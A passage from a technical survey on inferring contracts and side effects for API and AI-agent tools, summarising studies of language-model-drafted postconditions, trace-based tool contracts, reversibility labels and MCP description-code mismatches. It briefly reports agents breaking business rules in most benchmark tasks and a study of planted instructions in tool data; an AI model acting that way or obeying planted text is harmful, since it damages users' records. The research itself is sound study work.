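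Many of its errors came from similar names and ambiguous words. It matched the request parameter `avatar`, an image to upload, with the response field `avatar_url`. It also mistook GitLab's search option "None", which finds issues without a milestone, for Python's null value, and this misreading led to 13 more incorrect tests.

RBCTest's tests flagged 46 mismatches between specifications and real responses. Almost half concerned dates and times, such as timestamps with fractions of a second that the documented format didn't include. At least one was a false alarm, because RBCTest checked the order of a list without accounting for the parameter that sets the sort direction.

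### Response values are not state changes

All the scores for SATORI and RBCTest concern the values in responses, so none of them measures whether a system can infer what a call changes. Judging by their names, only two of SATORI's 17 test operations change anything, the ones that create a repository and a playlist. For those two, the evaluation compared the response with its labels and didn't read the stored record afterwards, so, as with AGORA+, it could miss the server's failure to save the change.

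One of the 22 real bugs concerned an effect. GitHub's API created 15 repositories with a different licence from the one requested. SATORI couldn't have found this bug, because the wrong licence was a valid value and only a comparison with the request exposed it. AGORA+ found it in nine runs out of ten, but only because the API's response reported the licence GitHub had assigned.

For deletePlayer, SATORI could add conditions on the fields of the returned player, such as the format of a date of birth. RBCTest could also check that the `pid` in the response matches the one in the request, and so reject a server that deletes player 42 but returns player 43's record. But like AGORA+'s invariants, these checks would accept all four mutants of deletePlayer if each returned the right record.

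Neither system covers enrolments, because they don't appear in the response. A current language model could easily turn the sentence "This also removes the player's enrolments" into a clause if prompted. But the documentation of deletePlayer contains no such sentence, so a model given only the documentation would have to guess whether deleting a player removes their enrolments.

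## Having language models draft preconditions and postconditions

SATORI and TRATTO both limit what a language model can write, SATORI with fixed questions and TRATTO with grammar rules. A model can also write a contract freely, as ordinary code. For deletePlayer it could write this line, in which `before` and `after` hold the records at the start and end of the call:

```python
after.enrolments == [e for e in before.enrolments if e.pid != pid]
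```

The line states that the player's own enrolments disappear and all the others stay the same. SATORI has no question that would produce it. A model that writes freely can produce such a line, but it can also produce conditions that are false, too weak or not valid code.

### The nl2postcond study

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) turned free drafting into a research task called nl2postcond. The model reads a function's header and English description, then writes a postcondition as an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if its condition is false.

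One description of a function that removes duplicates doesn't make clear whether the function should turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 3, 4] or [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. Each postcondition has only one meaning, so the programmer can pick the one they intended.

The study used two kinds of prompt, each with and without a correct implementation of the function, for four prompts in total. The "base" prompt asked for a postcondition covering the whole function, and the "simple" prompt asked for one covering just an aspect of it.

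Endres and colleagues used 164 short Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. They counted a postcondition as correct if it held in every test of the correct program. To measure strength, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and another 200 with deliberate errors. They kept the wrong programs that each failed a different set of tests, typically about 55 per problem, and calculated what share of them each correct postcondition rejected. Because these programs were complete attempts at the problem, their errors are more like real mistakes than those in ordinary mutants, which differ from the correct program in one or two places.

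| Model | Prompt | Correct, description only | Correct, with code | Wrong programs rejected, description only | Wrong programs rejected, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | base | 63% | 71% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | simple | 77% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | base | 46% | 49% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | simple | 55% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| StarChat | base | 21% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| StarChat | simple | 25% | 23% | 24% | 36% |

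All three models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's postconditions were correct more often but much weaker. Only about 9% of them rejected every wrong program, compared with 35% for the base prompt.

Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of GPT-4's simple postconditions by type. Nearly half included a type check, such as "the result is a whole number", and these postconditions rejected only 27% of the wrong programs. Equations, such as "the first item is twice the input", rejected 89% but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions.

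The study also used 525 historical bugs from Java projects, with both the faulty and the repaired code available. A postcondition distinguished a bug if it held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code. Postconditions from GPT-4 and StarChat together distinguished 64 bugs, or 12%. In one, a text-wrapping function produced lines that were too long. Its documentation gave the maximum width, and GPT-4 turned this into a check on the length of every line.

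Finding these 64 bugs took up to 40 attempts per function, and recognising a success required the repaired code, which a developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have. At best, 39% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct for the repaired functions, so most of the alarms could be false.

Endres and colleagues also ran Daikon on 101 bugs that either their method or a rival test generator had found. Daikon produced a postcondition that distinguished the bug for only three of them, and two of those postconditions were overfitted to the tests. For example, Daikon reported that a function always returns about 1.0 or 1.5, while GPT-4 wrote that the result is at least 0, which is true in general. The comparison is unfair to Daikon because it leaves out any bugs that only Daikon would have found.

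### One function, three drafts

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use the example of a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. Here are three drafts of its postcondition, with the two tests that tell them apart:

| Draft | Condition | Correct output: −2 for [−5, −2, −10] | Wrong output: 20 for [5, 2, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the result is in the list, and no item is larger | accepts | rejects |
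| False | the same, and the result is at least 0 | **rejects** | rejects |
| Weak | no item is larger than the result | accepts | **accepts** |

The false draft passes every test whose list contains a positive number, so a tester has to think to try a list of negative numbers. The weak draft is true of every correct run, so only a wrong output can expose it. A test suite for contracts therefore needs wrong outputs as well as right ones.

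The exact draft still depends on the precondition, because an empty list has no largest number and the postcondition would reject any result the function returned for an empty list.

### Fresh tasks and newer models

The 164 Python problems have been public for years, so a model may have seen them and their solutions in training. Prasetya and colleagues therefore rewrote 40 of them. One original problem asks for the numbers in a list that have no even digit. The new version asks for the numbers that have a digit divisible by k, counting the digit 0 as always divisible.

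The 24 models received each description with a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no code. Each model had to state the condition in English, then write it as a Python function. A draft counted as correct only if it agreed with the reference condition on every test, including tests with wrong outputs. This standard is stricter than the one in the nl2postcond study, which accepted weak postconditions as correct.

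Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 78% of its preconditions and postconditions correct. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, reached 47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from early 2025, so a current model would probably do better. The result is good evidence that models can draft contracts for unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't show how much memorisation helped in earlier studies, because the models didn't attempt the original problems under the same rules.

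The weaker open models mostly failed by writing invalid code or a long explanation with no usable code. The better models made subtler mistakes. No model solved a task about finding the text with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as a run of the same letter. Drafts by Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests but counted "11" as a stutter, although 1 is not a letter. In another task, some of Claude's drafts treated a vertical tab as a space, an error partly due to the description, which didn't rule this out.

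Mistakes like these can get past tests that run every branch of the code, as the handwritten tests did. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that passed those tests, 32 (9.6%) failed when Prasetya and colleagues added automatically generated tests.

*POSTCONDBENCH* uses longer functions, 420 in all, from 121 real Python and Java projects. The code is public and the models may have seen it, but the reference postconditions were written for the benchmark. The scores are much lower:

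| Model | Correct | Correct and rejects every mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% |

These figures are averages over three kinds of prompt, containing the code, the documentation or both. Claude's postconditions were correct more often than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 more often wrote a postcondition that rejected every mutant. With five attempts per function, GPT-5 produced at least one correct set of postconditions for 80% of the functions and a complete set for 45%, but this helps only if there is a way to identify the good attempt.

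Longer functions were harder. When Claude saw only the code, 39% of its drafts were complete for functions of fewer than 20 lines, but only 8% for those of 40 lines or more. Functions that relied on other code from the same project were also harder than self-contained ones. The operations behind a web API usually rely on a lot of other code, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well models would do on tools.

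### What goes wrong in a draft

To find out why drafts fail, the *POSTCONDBENCH* researchers examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by GPT-5 and Claude:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Misuse of the contract notation | 54% |
| A claim that neither the code nor the documentation supports | 34% |
| Mismatched brackets or other basic syntax errors | 6% |
| Failure to allow for an empty value | 6% |

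Many of the notation errors came from confusing the state before the call with the state after it. In the tournament API, a similar mistake would be to write a contract for postPlayer that looks up the new player before the call, because the lookup needs the player's identifier, which the caller learns only from the response.

Adding a short guide to the notation raised Claude's share of correct drafts from 63% to 81% and its share of complete drafts from 21% to 28%. Part of the gain may come from the choice of prompt, because the guide went only into the prompt that contained both code and documentation, while the 63% and 21% figures are averages over all three prompts.

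Notation errors often show up when the code crashes or doesn't compile. Unsupported claims, such as "no other record changes" for deletePlayer, are more dangerous because they can look reasonable.

A missing precondition is another common fault. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number, which the function's description assumes is greater than 1 and not prime. A model asked only for a postcondition wrote that the result is a prime factor of the input. This was true in all the tests, but a verifier tried the input 1, which has no prime factors, and reported a bug in a correct program.

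Richter and Wehrheim compared this way of prompting with asking for a full contract, using the original 164 problems. They counted a draft as sound if the verifier found no counterexample within 60 seconds. An invalid input that the draft allowed also counted as a counterexample.

| Model | Prompt asks for | Passes the tests | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | postcondition | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | full contract | 89% | 81% |
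| GPT-4o | postcondition | 76% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | full contract | 81% | 73% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | postcondition | 59% | 12% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | full contract | 74% | 67% |

Most of the difference follows from the scoring, because a draft with no precondition will usually allow invalid inputs. But the postconditions improved too. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the correct preconditions for both kinds of draft, the postconditions from the full-contract prompt were still sound about 10 percentage points more often. Asking for both parts is clearly the better prompt and seems to have no drawbacks. Strength remained a problem, since at most 30% of the full contracts were both sound and strong enough for the verifier to catch every mutant.

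### Contracts that need their own definitions

Some contracts are hard to write because the notation has no built-in term for a concept they need. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a C function that adds up the digits of a number in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*. The contract language has no built-in digit sum, so the contract has to define it as the last digit plus the digit sum of the rest. The postcondition is then a single line. A contract for the tournament API might similarly define a "full" tournament as one with as many enrolments as places.

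A model can add lemmas and axioms to support such definitions. The verifier must prove a lemma before using it, but it accepts an axiom without proof. Axioms are convenient but risky, because a false one can make a false contract pass verification.

Chen and colleagues tested six models on 49 C programs, with and without these extra constructs:

| Model | Programs verified, basic notation | Programs verified, all constructs allowed |
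|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 43 |

These scores overstate the quality of the first drafts. After each failed check, the system deleted the clauses that the verifier had rejected and tried again, and a program counted as a success if any of five runs succeeded. In a second experiment, the model rewrote the faulty clauses instead, as in the earlier system SpecGen, and most scores rose. The programs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues changed the code that calls each function, partly to reduce the benefit of memorisation. This change also made very weak contracts less likely to pass.

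When told to use axioms, GPT-3.5 often used the basic notation instead. The stronger models mostly complied, and when they didn't, they usually kept the definitions and left out only the axioms. Drafts with axioms were less reliable. Excluding GPT-3.5, about 20% of the programs verified with axioms succeeded in only one of the five runs, compared with 8% for the basic notation.

### Drafting from code or from documentation

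In the nl2postcond study, showing the model a correct implementation made no significant difference to correctness on the short Python problems, whose descriptions were fairly complete. On the real Java projects, showing it the code helped, even though that code was buggy. GPT-4's share of correct postconditions rose from 32% to 39%, and the number of bugs they caught rose from 35 to 47. The comments in these projects were less complete than the Python descriptions, and more of the drafts failed to compile when the model hadn't seen the code.

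The model in the nl2postcond study had both the code and its comments, which could contradict the code, whereas a model that sees only faulty code has nothing to compare it with. This difference may explain why the study's result seems to conflict with the finding that tests generated from faulty code detect fewer faults.

Code appears to be a better source than documentation for drafting strong postconditions. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, the gap between how often drafts were correct and how often they rejected every mutant was largest when the drafts were based on documentation alone. Adding documentation to the code narrowed the gap only slightly.

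Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MASTOR*, apply the idea to web APIs written in Java. Their tool, MASTOR, drafts checks from an API's source code in four steps:

1. For each operation, collect the file that handles it and every project file that this file imports, directly or indirectly.
2. Have a language model extract the parameters, their constraints and the possible responses, and set aside anything in the OpenAPI specification that the code doesn't confirm.
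3. Have the model write test inputs with the expected status codes and response fields, including some sequences of several calls.
4. Have a second model criticise the result, and revise it once.

The source code contains many rules that the API's specification omits. For example, the source clearly shows that an operation that looks up a country by its country code returns a 400 error unless the country code has two or three characters.

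Deng and colleagues compared MASTOR with SATORI and with a single prompt containing the raw source code, on 50 operations from 13 APIs. They scored each method by the share of mutants it caught:

| Method | Input | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| MASTOR | source code | 69.9% |
| One prompt | source code | 39.8% |
| SATORI | OpenAPI specification | 20.5% |

The comparison favours code, partly because the mutants were small changes to the same source code that the first two methods had read. MASTOR also predicts the response to one input, such as the value 10 for a given pair of arguments, whereas SATORI looks for conditions that every response should meet. A mutant is more likely to violate a specific prediction, but such a prediction isn't a contract and doesn't help an agent with other inputs. The averages also cover slightly different sets of operations, because SATORI produced nothing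 for those without a response schema. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the code contains a lot of information that the specification lacks.

MASTOR did better than the single prompt partly because of its review step. Removing that step lowered the average score across the 13 APIs by 7.2 points. The whole process cost $11.52 for all 13, compared with $0.97 for the single prompts.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a tool reading only the implementation may treat a bug as correct behaviour. Three engineers checked the output for 30 operations against the source and found no systematic errors, but such a check can't reveal errors in the source itself.

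Suppose again that the designer of deletePlayer wanted finished tournaments to keep their enrolments, but the programmer forgot. The two kinds of input could lead to these drafts:

| Input | Possible draft about enrolments | For an agent predicting the result | For a tester looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | nothing | leaves out the loss | misses the bug |
| Documentation | "enrolments don't change" | false | raises an alarm, even when the deletion is intended |
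| Code | "all the player's enrolments disappear" | accurate | accepts the bug as correct |

Code is a better input than documentation for predicting what a call will do. A tester could use both and ask the developers about each disagreement. But the provider of a remote tool often keeps the source code private, so the tester may not have that choice.

Even with the source, the model may not be given the code that produces some of a tool's effects. The Java code for deletePlayer might only delete the player, while a rule in the database removes the enrolments. MASTOR follows Java imports, so it could miss a rule stored elsewhere. Deng and colleagues mention a similar gap for Java classes that the program reaches only through configuration files.

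### From pure functions to tools that change state

Most of the short Python problems involve pure functions, which compute a result and change nothing. Testing such a function requires only an input and an output, whereas testing deletePlayer also requires suitable records and observer calls.

Take the earlier test that deletes player 200 while player 51 is enrolled in the same tournament. Three drafts could describe the result:

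| Draft | Test that exposes the fault |
|---|---|
| Weak: player 200 is gone | a faulty version also removes player 51's enrolment, and the draft accepts it |
| False: player 200 is gone and the enrolments are unchanged | the real tool removes player 200's enrolment, and the draft rejects it |
| Exact for players and enrolments: player 200 and that player's enrolments are gone, and all other players and enrolments are unchanged | none |

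The false draft would pass a benchmark that deleted only players without enrolments, and logs and probes have the same limitation. High scores on pure functions do not rule out this problem.

*POSTCONDBENCH* offers some evidence on state, since many of its functions belong to objects with stored data. It examines 50 cases in which a correct draft failed to reject a mutant. In 78% the draft constrained the return value too loosely, and in 16% it failed to constrain the object's state. One of the drafts in the second group checked several of an object's fields but not the one that the mutant had changed. The 16% is not an estimate for tools like deletePlayer, whose main purpose is to change something. The stored data was also inside the program rather than on a remote server.

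Some notations make frame conditions easier to include. The language that Chen and colleagues used has an `assigns` clause, which lists the memory that a function may modify. Everything else must stay the same, as with the write footprints in EffectWorld. The digit-sum function, for instance, has the clause `assigns \nothing`. Plain Python assertions have no equivalent clause, so the model has to write assertions that compare every record that should stay unchanged. But `assigns` covers only the program's memory, so it can't list rows in a remote database.

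MASTOR can check some effects on stored records by making a sequence of calls, such as creating a user and then reading it back. Only 263 of its 10,022 checks used these sequences, but removing them lowered the average score by 3.7 points. In principle, a sequence could expose a side effect by enrolling a player, deleting the player and then listing the enrolments. Deng and colleagues don't report how many sequences exposed such side effects.

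In one of their own examples, a sequence of calls to the same API can't verify an operation's effect. The operation, `POST /contribute`, charges a donor's card through the payment service Stripe. The code takes the amount from the request and sets the currency to euros, but the response confirms only that the API accepted the request. A model that reads the code could draft the postcondition "Stripe has charged this amount in euros". Testing it would require access to Stripe's records, or a stand-in for Stripe that logs the charges it receives.

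## Combining documents and execution records for agent tools

When a tool's source code is private, documents and traces are the main evidence of what it does. Each can reveal effects that the other misses, so it makes sense to combine them. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) does this for agent tools by having a language model draft a contract from a tool's schema, documentation and traces. Agents using these contracts completed 98% of the test tasks, but the tests made the traces unusually informative and didn't cover side effects.

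### What the contracts are for

A Contract2Tool contract has four fields: the state variables a tool requires, the state variables it produces, a risk label (such as low, medium or high) and an optional cost. For a tool that moves a calendar event, it might look like this:

```
tool:      update_event
requires:  event_id, new_time
produces:  event_updated
risk:      high
```

Babu and Iyer's *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses the contracts to filter which tools an agent sees at each step. The filter looks for the shortest chain of tools that leads from the variables the agent already has to the goal, and shows the agent only the first tool in that chain.

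Suppose a user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment. The agent starts with a date, a description and a new time. `search_events` produces the `event_id` that `update_event` requires, so the filter shows the agent `search_events` first and then `update_event`, but never `create_event` or `delete_event`. The filter also needs the goal, here `event_updated`, and *GIST-CMTF* (2026) points out that even an accurate contract doesn't supply it.

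### From evidence to contract

1. Collect the evidence about a tool. Babu and Iyer compare six versions: the name alone, the name and description, those plus the schema, all of that plus short documentation, traces, and documentation with traces.
2. Have a language model fill in the four fields.
3. Map its wording to a fixed vocabulary. "Event identifier", for example, becomes `event_id`.
4. Validate the result. The program removes duplicates, checks that every variable and risk label is an allowed one, and rejects malformed drafts or marks them as invalid.

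The traces include the state before and after each call. Subtracting the first from the second gives the state difference:

```
before:      date, event_description, new_time
call:        search_events
after:       date, event_description, new_time, event_id
difference:  event_id
```

A failed call could suggest a missing precondition in a similar way, but the experiments relied mainly on successful calls.

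### Scores by type of evidence

The benchmark has 100 invented tools, mostly for calendars, email and files, with some from unrelated areas as distractors. Each has a reference contract. These are average scores across several models, with F1 again combining precision and recall:

| Evidence | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 | Risk label accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
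| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Those plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Those plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The jump in the precondition score from 0.72 to 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the required variables in the published examples are the tool's inputs, which the schema lists. A contract for deletePlayer in this style would require that the agent has an identifier (`pid`), but not that the player exists.

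The effect score fell as the models got more to read. The calendar search shows one way this can happen. Several models inferred that the tool produces a list of events, which is a sensible description, but the reference contract contains a single `event_id`. Babu and Iyer accept that either answer could be reasonable, but the filter needs an exact match. If no contract lists `event_id` as a product, the filter can't find a way to reach `update_event`.

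Giving the models execution traces along with the documentation fixed this. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 and 0.99. Only 77% of Opus's contracts and 74% of Sonnet's matched the reference exactly. Given the high scores on preconditions and effects, most of the mismatches were probably in the risk labels.

### Choosing the next tool

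Babu and Iyer then tested whether the filter would show the right tool at each of the 283 steps in the correct solutions to 102 tasks.

| Source of the contracts | Right tool | Wrong tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, schema or documentation | 84.1% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3, schema or documentation | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, traces, with or without documentation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

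The 84.1% corresponds to 45 failed steps, but these may come from only a few faulty contracts. The tasks follow a small set of patterns, such as moving an event or drafting a reply, so one wrong contract for `search_events` could cause a failure in every task that begins with a calendar search.

Finally, four models attempted the tasks as agents:

| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
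|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five that share the most words with the task | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| All whose preconditions hold | 62.0% | 4,648 |
| Next tool, by the reference contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Next tool, by Opus 4.8's contracts from documentation and traces | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed 96% of the tasks with the reference contracts and 92% with the inferred ones. The averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which almost always failed even with the reference contracts.

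An agent that sees only the right tool has little to decide, so the high scores in the last two rows are unsurprising. Strong models may not need this help. In the earlier *ToolChoiceConfusion* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools visible, and the filter mainly made it cheaper to run.

### Why the traces worked so well

The perfect score for traces is weak evidence of how well real logs would work. The tools were simulated, and after each successful call the simulator added the tool's "produced" variables to the state. Those variables are the effects in the reference contract, so the difference between the states before and after a call already contained the answer the model was scored on.

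The traces also came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they covered the tools the test needed. A real log could easily omit the one call that matters, as happened with the five deletions of players without enrolments. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real traces may be sparse, noisy and biased towards common workflows.

The fixed vocabulary removed another difficulty, because someone had already decided which facts about the state to name. With a real tool, an inference program might have to identify enrolments as something a deletion can change.

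### Effects that these contracts can't express

In this benchmark the state is a set of variables that can only grow. A call adds what it produces and removes nothing, like a STRIPS action with an add list but no delete list. A contract for deletePlayer could be:

```
tool:      deletePlayer
requires:  pid
produces:  player_deleted
risk:      high
```

Like the MCP hints, this contract would be the same whatever happened to the player's enrolments. The reference contract can't represent enrolments, so the benchmark can't penalise a model for leaving them out.

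The registry includes destructive tools, such as `delete_event` and `delete_file`, only as distractors. Hiding them from an agent that doesn't need them improves safety, but this doesn't help when the agent's task is to delete something. The 98% success rate therefore shows that the contracts are good enough for choosing tools in this simulation, but provides no evidence that the chosen tools have safe effects.

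Contracts that a program checks after each call can have the same gap. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a Hoare-style precondition and postcondition based on its documentation. ToolGate skips a tool if the precondition fails, and discards the tool's output if the postcondition fails. On tasks with real MCP servers, this clearly helped GPT-5.2:

| Checks in use | Average success |
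|---|---|
| Both | 57.0% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

But the postconditions in the published examples concern the response. One requires every video in a list of search results to have a title and a web address. Another rejects a weather report for omitting the humidity, although the user only asked what the weather was like and the report gave the temperature and said it was sunny.

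After a rejection, ToolGate tries another tool. This is fine for fetching a weather report, but if postPlayer had created a player and returned an incomplete record, the next tool might create a second player.

### State differences from a real database

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much richer state differences. Its test environment runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and other business records. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which react automatically to database changes.

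In one example, an agent assigns equipment to a user. A workflow lowers the user's security clearance because the user now has more than three items. A second workflow then takes away any item that requires a higher clearance, but the agent sees only that its own calls succeeded.

An audit log records these changes. Each entry gives the table, column, old value and new value, so the log can show losses as well as gains. The published log for one update contains 88 entries across four tables.

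Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 long tasks with rules they must not break, such as a limit on how many support incidents one user can have. The table shows how often the agents finished a task without breaking a rule:

| Model | With tool responses only | With audit logs too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

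Every model did better when given the state differences, but most attempts still failed. These models are about a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

When the models had to predict the audit log before a call, their accuracy was below 30%. They tended to leave out side effects, such as the change to a table of performance metrics when someone reports an incident. The scoring was strict, because a prediction had to match all four values in an entry, and models often wrote a username where the database uses an internal identifier. Still, the result suggests that models can't reliably infer a particular company's hidden rules from general knowledge.

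Logs like these would test Contract2Tool's method much better than its own simulated traces, because they would show whether a model can turn 88 changed values into a short, accurate contract and separate the effects of the call from unrelated changes. However, Gupta and colleagues note that audit logs can be slow and expensive and often require special access, so an outside user of a tool may never see them.

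### Planning models written by language models

Researchers in automated planning have a longer record of generating action descriptions with deletions. They usually write them in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. In PDDL, deletePlayer could look like this:

```lisp
(:action deletePlayer
  :parameters (?p - player)
  :precondition (registered ?p)
  :effect (and (not (registered ?p))
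               (forall (?t - tournament)
                 (not (enrolled ?p ?t)))))
```

The two `not` terms are deletions, and the second covers the enrolments.

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write such descriptions for 41 actions from short texts. GPT-4 handled one action at a time and kept a growing list of the conditions it had defined, so that later actions could reuse them. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors:

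| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Package delivery | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Changing tyres | 13 | 108 | 4 |

That is 1.4 errors per action on average, and 2.4 for the household robot. GPT-3.5 made at least 350 errors on the same actions.

Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, which an automatic checker can find, and the other 56 were factual. For example, GPT-4 left out the condition that a robot can't pick up an object with other things stacked on top. Its description of mashing a potato also didn't delete the fact that the potato can be picked up.

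GPT-4 fixed all 56 errors, but only after people noticed them and sent it 59 messages. Using the corrected models, a conventional planner then solved 95% of the household tasks and all the delivery tasks. These success rates don't measure how well the first drafts would have worked.

Later studies found the same kinds of error in other language models. *Text2World* (2025) reports semantic errors, such as wrong or missing preconditions and effects, in 64% of the planning models that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and syntax errors in 12%. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) sampled 20 failures per model. On a block-stacking task, Llama 3.1 70B made syntax errors in all 20, while GPT models more often wrote valid PDDL with the wrong meaning. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but valid syntax remains poor evidence that an effect is correct.

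Some systems also limit which effects a model may write. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a planning system with 21 agents, one of which removes conditions that the original task doesn't support. Its instructions ban conditional effects, the PDDL feature that includes the `forall` in the example above. Under that rule, the description of deletePlayer would have to list each tournament separately or omit the enrolments.

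### Inferred risk labels

A risk label is much less informative than a list of effects, but it may be enough to decide when an agent should ask for permission. Automatic classification is attractive because there are so many tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) automatically classified 177,436 public MCP tools by task and by what was at stake.

Contract2Tool's models got about a third of the risk labels wrong, and adding schemas and documentation to the descriptions made no difference. Babu and Iyer argue that risk depends on the user's intention, permissions and company policy, which schemas don't contain. They recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things.

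Other systems report higher figures for different kinds of label. *AgentBound* (Bühler, 2025) generated access policies for MCP servers from their source code with 80.9% accuracy. Like Android app permissions, these policies limit what a server can access but don't describe what each call does with that access.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used only tool descriptions to judge how an attacker might plant instructions in the data a tool reads. Its labels agreed with human ones in 77% to 87% of cases, depending on the question. The human evaluators also saw only the descriptions, so a misleading description could have led both to wrong labels.

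*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) labels tools by whether a call can be reversed. The scale runs from R0, for read-only tools, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. R1 means that the old state can be restored exactly. This requires that the agent has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

With AI assistance, they drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, leaving two unrated:

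| Class | Draft labels in the sample | Labels after review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | 34 | 65 |

The review kept 75 labels, raised 67 and lowered six, removing nearly every claim of exact restoration. The review was not independent, because Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings, so the share of changed labels is not an error rate. Some differences also came from unclear rules, such as whether to count a notification that a change happens to trigger. Still, about half the labels changed, which is a good reason not to rely on the first draft.

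Waghmare and Sufi also tested a few labels by running the tools. The draft label for `git_commit`, which saves changes to a code repository, was R1 because a standard command undoes it. But when the commit completed a merge of two versions, that command didn't restore everything. In another test, restoring a file to its earlier contents erased work that someone else had since added.

Similarly, a backup made before deletePlayer would probably leave out the enrolments unless the agent already knew about the cascade.

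*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about rules drafted by a language model and doesn't use them until a person approves them. It relies on rules that a person wrote for each tool, and blocks a call unless it finds a sufficiently reliable way to reverse it. Even with handwritten rules, it improved agents' scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. The scores measured task performance, so preventing a harmful call would do little to raise them.

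## How often tool descriptions disagree with the code

Most methods for inferring contracts rely partly on the provider's own description of a tool. If that description is false, a method that reads it perfectly will still infer a false contract. The census of MCP hints counted servers' declarations without checking whether they were true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools with the tools' source code. The paper's program flagged 11.2% as inconsistent, though the true share is probably closer to 13%.

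### Seven types of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a description paired with code. The description includes the tool's name and schema, because the model sees those too. Φ stands for the tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on the environment. A tool is inconsistent if:

```
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act    or    Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

A description disagrees with the code if the tool's main function differs from what the description claims, or if the tool has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose. The second condition covers only undisclosed effects, so an unnecessary warning that a search may write to the disk doesn't count.

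The first condition covers four types of inconsistency and the second covers three:

| Type | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | searches local files by name |
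| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | first indexes the whole disk |
| Undeclared state change | Search local files by name | also lets every user modify the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | also uploads the query to a remote server |

These faults lead to different errors in a contract. An overclaimed function becomes a false postcondition. An undeclared function or effect leaves a gap in the contract or, if the contract has a frame condition, makes that condition false. An ambiguous description supports very few clauses.

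Real tools had similar faults. One was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Another was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service.

### How DCIChecker works

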